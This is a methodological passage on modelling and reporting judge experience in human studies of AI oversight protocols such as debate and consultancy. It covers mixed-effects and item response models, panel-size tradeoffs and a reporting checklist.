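It is now fairly common for statistical models to include the questions as well as the judges. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which tested 86 programmers, used random effects for both the participants and the items they judged, to account for differences in ability and difficulty and for each person giving several answers.

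A study of oversight should also include experience. For a study of debate and consultancy, a reasonable model is:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂ log₂(*n*) + β₃*s* + β₄*B* + β₅*C* log₂(*n*) + judge + question

The variables are:

- *C* is 1 for consultancy and 0 for debate.
- *n* is the case's number in the judge's whole record, including practice, so the first case has *n* = 1.
- *s* is the number of cases the judge has already completed in this sitting.
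- *B* is 1 if the judge has already completed a block of cases under the other protocol, and 0 otherwise.

The judge and question terms are random effects, with positive values for strong judges and easy questions. Because of the logarithm, each extra case of practice has a smaller effect than the one before, so going from 10 cases to 20 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. With enough data, researchers can also let the gap between protocols vary by judge, as Michael and colleagues did, or let the rate of learning vary by judge.

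| Term | What it tells researchers | Designs that can't estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| β₁, consultancy | How much worse a new judge does with consultancy | Each protocol has its own few questions, so an easy set looks like a good protocol |
| β₂, practice | How much each doubling of experience helps | Everyone judges one case, or everyone gets the questions in the same order |
| β₃, position in the sitting | How much accuracy falls as a sitting goes on | Everyone works in a single sitting |
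| β₄, block order | Whether practice with the other protocol helps or harms | Everyone uses the protocols in the same order |
| β₅, practice × consultancy | Whether practice helps more with consultancy than with debate | Judges use each protocol at only one stage of their experience |
| Variance between judges | How much judges differ in skill | Each judge gives one verdict |
| Variance between questions | How much questions differ in difficulty | Each question gets one verdict |

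For some of these designs, the software will still produce an estimate. If everyone works in a single sitting, the model separates the effect of practice from that of tiredness only by assuming that practice follows a logarithmic curve and tiredness a straight line. If the true curves have other shapes, both estimates may be wrong, and the output will not show it.

Block order has a similar problem. If everyone starts with debate, every consultancy has *B* = 1 and every debate has *B* = 0, so β₁ and β₄ cannot be estimated separately. Balancing the orders fixes this, but *B* still changes at the same case number for every judge. Ho and Min's design avoids that second problem by having some judges repeat their first protocol. To allow for unequal carryover, researchers also need a separate β₄ for each order.

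The term for practice with consultancy (β₅) matters most for deciding whether results from beginners apply to trained staff. The table shows the accuracy of a typical, rested judge who has used only one protocol, when β₅ is 0 and when it is 0.1. Both cases use example values of 1.1 for β₀, −0.7 for β₁ and 0.15 for β₂.

| | Case 1 | Case 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 75% | 86% |
| Consultancy, β₅ = 0 | 60% | 76% |
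| Consultancy, β₅ = 0.1 | 60% | 84% |

With a β₅ of 0.1, practice nearly closes the gap. Even when β₅ is zero, the gap narrows from 15 points to about 10, because the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller difference in accuracy near 100%. Researchers should therefore report both the coefficient and the predicted percentages. A reader who sees only a narrower gap in percentage points might wrongly conclude that practice helps more with consultancy.

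The equation omits transcript quality. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judge, even when two judges had the same question and protocol. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers couldn't tell whether this gain came mainly from cancelling out judges' mistakes or poor performances by the honest debater. If several judges had read each transcript, a random effect for transcripts could have helped separate the two.

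### Item response models

Psychologists developed item response models to score tests in which people answer different questions. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is:

log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's skill − question's difficulty

A judge with a skill of 2 has an 82% chance of being right on a question with a difficulty of 0.5, but only a 50% chance on a question with a difficulty of 2. The model estimates skill and difficulty together, so if two judges both get 80% right, the one who had harder questions gets the higher skill estimate. The model is much the same as the mixed-effects model with only its judge and question terms, and researchers can add terms for protocol and practice.

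A more flexible version also estimates how well each question separates strong judges from weak ones. If strong judges get a question wrong more often than weak judges do, its answer key is worth rechecking because it may be wrong.

These models can compare judges who saw different questions only if something connects the question sets. If two groups of judges share no questions, a difference in their scores could come from skill or from question difficulty, and the model can't separate the two unless the researchers assigned judges or questions at random.

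Khan and colleagues ran seven preliminary experiments with the same panel of judges and new questions each time. The shared panel can put the question sets on a common scale, but only if the judges' skill stayed the same. If every judge had improved by the same amount, the verdicts would look the same as if the later questions had been easier. An item response model therefore couldn't measure learning from these experiments, even if the protocol and the AI model had stayed the same.

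With few judges, the difficulty estimates are poor. Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each question under each protocol. If five judges are each right 88% of the time, all five will be right on 53% of questions, even if the questions are equally hard. Those verdicts put no upper limit on how easy a question might be. The software solves this by assuming that each question is probably close to average difficulty, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The more flexible version usually needs hundreds of judges.

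Estimates of how much judges differ in skill are also unreliable in small panels. Even if researchers knew the exact skill of each of 19 judges, their estimate of the variance would have a standard error of about a third of the true variance. With five judges, the standard error would be about 70% of the true variance.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows problems that can arise with only two judges, both AI models in this case. When the researchers analysed the judges separately, the experimental condition appeared to have opposite effects on them. One judge's estimate was extreme because it had got almost nothing right in the baseline condition, and an odds ratio becomes extreme when one of the odds is close to zero. The researchers also tried to let effects vary in the main model, but they got a singular fit, which usually means that the software has estimated a variance as zero,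 so they went back to a simpler model. A singular fit can occur because there is too little data to measure differences between judges or questions, so it doesn't show that they are all alike.

### Many judges or many cases

Researchers who can collect only 1,000 verdicts have to choose between more judges and more cases per judge. The table uses the same assumptions as the first example, with an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation in skill of 10 points.

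| | 20 judges, 50 cases each | 50 judges, 20 cases each | 250 judges, 4 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of average accuracy | 2.5 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error of one judge's accuracy | 6 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Learning that the study can follow | Up to the 50th case | Up to the 20th case | Only the first four cases |

Using many judges with few cases each is better for estimating how accurate a certain kind of person is on average. Studying learning, or finding out whether particular people are good enough to do the job, works better with few judges who each see many cases. Such a study with 20 judges can show in detail how those 20 perform, but a different 20 might learn faster or slower.

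Larger panels also need more total training time. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent a median of 18 minutes on the tutorial and 29 minutes answering four questions. At that rate, 250 judges would spend a total of 75 hours on tutorials.

Having only a few verdicts per judge can also make the model hard to fit. Recchia and colleagues had planned random effects for both participants and questions, along with several other variables. Some of these models gave singular fits, and others failed to converge, meaning that the software didn't reach a stable solution. The researchers reported the full models where they had results, along with simpler models without the random effects. Where both versions gave results, they led to the same conclusions about the hypotheses. Reporting both is good practice, although it would be better still to decide before the study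 which terms to drop first.

For a study of learning limited to 1,000 verdicts, 50 judges with 20 cases each is a sensible compromise. This design gives a fairly precise average and keeps following judges after they have got used to the interface. Detecting a modest improvement would take more verdicts.

### What existing guidance asks about experience

Readers can't use even a good model of judge skill unless the paper reports how much practice the judges had. Several reporting standards cover human judges, but they focus on who the judges were and how researchers prepared them.

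*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for studies in which people evaluate language software, has the most direct question about evaluators' preparation. Researchers use the form to report what training or practice evaluators had before starting, including any introductory explanations and practice evaluations. They also report how they recruited evaluators and what else they know about them, with numbers for each subgroup.

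Asking directly about evaluators' training doesn't always produce a useful answer. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether legal sentences keep their meaning, says in its completed datasheet that the evaluators needed no legal training because they already knew the field. The answer doesn't show whether they had practised the rating task. The form would be more useful if it had separate questions about knowledge of the subject, the task and the model.

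Newer standards differ in how much detail they call for about human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers reports on the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models. When a report compares a model with people, the standard calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. *SPHERE* (2025) labels evaluators by whether they are experts in the field and whether they are the intended users. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to explain how they trained judges and controlled quality.

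These questions would help readers tell a panel of lawyers from a panel of crowdworkers. But the answers describe judges at the start of the study, and a judge with no experience in the first week may have completed 150 cases by the last.

### A reporting list for oversight studies

Studies of oversight should report ten things about their judges' experience. The table lists them and fills them in for the main test by Khan and colleagues, one of the best-documented studies of this kind.

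| What to report | What the paper reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience with the subject, debates and AI models | Fluent English and strong general reasoning, vetted by the recruitment platform | Experience with debates or AI models |
| Training time | One week of training, then one or two hours on a calibration game | Hours worked during the week |
| Practice items | 24 training cases (six per protocol), 24 selection cases, and 2,362 verdicts in seven preliminary experiments | The number each judge completed |
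| Feedback policy | Correct answers and a score during training, and no answers afterwards | Nothing important |
| Cases per judge and per protocol | 47 cases assigned to each judge, in roughly equal numbers for four protocols | Exact numbers, and who left cases unfinished |
| Order of cases and protocols | Questions in random order, with protocols assigned to questions by a Latin square | Nothing important |
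| Session length | Four weeks to complete the 47 cases | Cases per sitting, breaks and time per case |
| Exclusions | Nine of 30 recruits removed, for low agreement with others or poor explanations | The accuracy of those removed |
| Changes to models and instructions | A dated list of experiments, with the models and main changes in each | Nothing important |
| Results for early and late cases | None | Accuracy under each protocol in the first and second halves |

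Some of the gaps are small. The paper reports 953 verdicts, 34 fewer than if all 21 judges had completed 47 cases. The missing verdicts could hardly change the result, unless most of them came from one protocol.

The amount of practice is less certain. The paper reports 6,476 verdicts in total, but the preliminary experiments, the main test, two later experiments, and 48 training and selection cases for each of the 30 recruits add up to only about 5,750. The other 700 or so may come from pilots or abandoned cases, but some judges could have had more practice than the listed experiments account for.

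Session length matters more. Khan and colleagues mention over a thousand hours of judging, or more than nine minutes per verdict. At that speed, the main test would take each judge about seven hours. A judge who did it all on the last day would have been more tired for most cases than one who spread it over four weeks.

The most serious omission is the comparison of early and late cases, because without it readers can't tell whether debate's advantage grew or shrank as judges gained experience. A small table would be enough, showing the accuracy, number of verdicts and number of judges for each protocol in each half, with separate rows for honest and dishonest consultants.

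Researchers can go further by publishing a file with one row per verdict. Each row should give the question, the transcript, the protocol, the correct answer, an anonymous code for the judge, the judge's answer and confidence, the date and time, and where the case falls in the sequence of all cases the judge has seen. The file should include practice cases and verdicts from judges who dropped out or were removed. Anyone could then fit the extended model, or try a different learning curve, without repeating the study.
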